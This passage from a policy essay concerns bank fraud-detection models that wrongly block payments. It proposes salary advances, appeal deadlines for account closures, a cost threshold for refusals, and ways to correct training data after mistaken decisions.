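A held salary is more urgent. Suppose a worker's first pay of €2,000 from a new employer arrives on a Friday, and the bank's model wrongly flags the account as one that criminals use to move stolen money. The new EU rules let the receiving bank return a payment if it has good reason to suspect fraud, and the worker would then have to ask the employer to pay again. Under this timetable, the worker gets €800 by Saturday, and a person examines the contract and payslip by the end of Monday.

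Some advances will go to criminals. If 20 of every 1,000 held salaries are fraudulent, the bank could lose €16,000, or about €16 for each honest worker it helps. Everyone should receive the advance automatically, so that it doesn't reveal whether the bank has filed a suspicious activity report. Legislators would have to protect the bank from liability for paying it, as British law already does for some small payments from suspect accounts.

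For a closure, the deadlines must fit within the 90 days. If a charity complains by day 14, the bank's answer is due around day 35. That leaves the ombudsman 40 days to decide and the charity 15 days to move its money if it loses. If the ombudsman is late, the account stays open. A bank that suspects serious crime could restrict the account at once, but the reviewer with access to the secret file should confirm that decision within five business days.

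Compensation also affects where the bank sets its threshold. Suppose the bank would bear the whole loss *L* if it let through a fraudulent transfer, and pays *C* for refusing an honest one. Ignoring other costs, it saves money by refusing whenever the probability of fraud is above

*C* / (*L* + *C*).

If *C* is zero, the bank gains by refusing a €900 transfer at any risk above zero. If *C* is €50, it gains only when the risk is above about 5%. But if only one in five wrongly refused customers claims the compensation, the average cost to the bank is €10 and that threshold falls to about 1%. Banks should therefore pay automatically whenever they discover a mistake, including through random checks.

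When the bank reverses a decision, it should also correct its training data. It can label the payment legitimate once the deadline for disputing it has passed, because a thief might also win an appeal. It should withdraw any warning it has shared and stop counting the refusal against the customer. Since many wrongly refused customers never appeal, the bank should train the model on its random sample of refusals as well as on the reversals.
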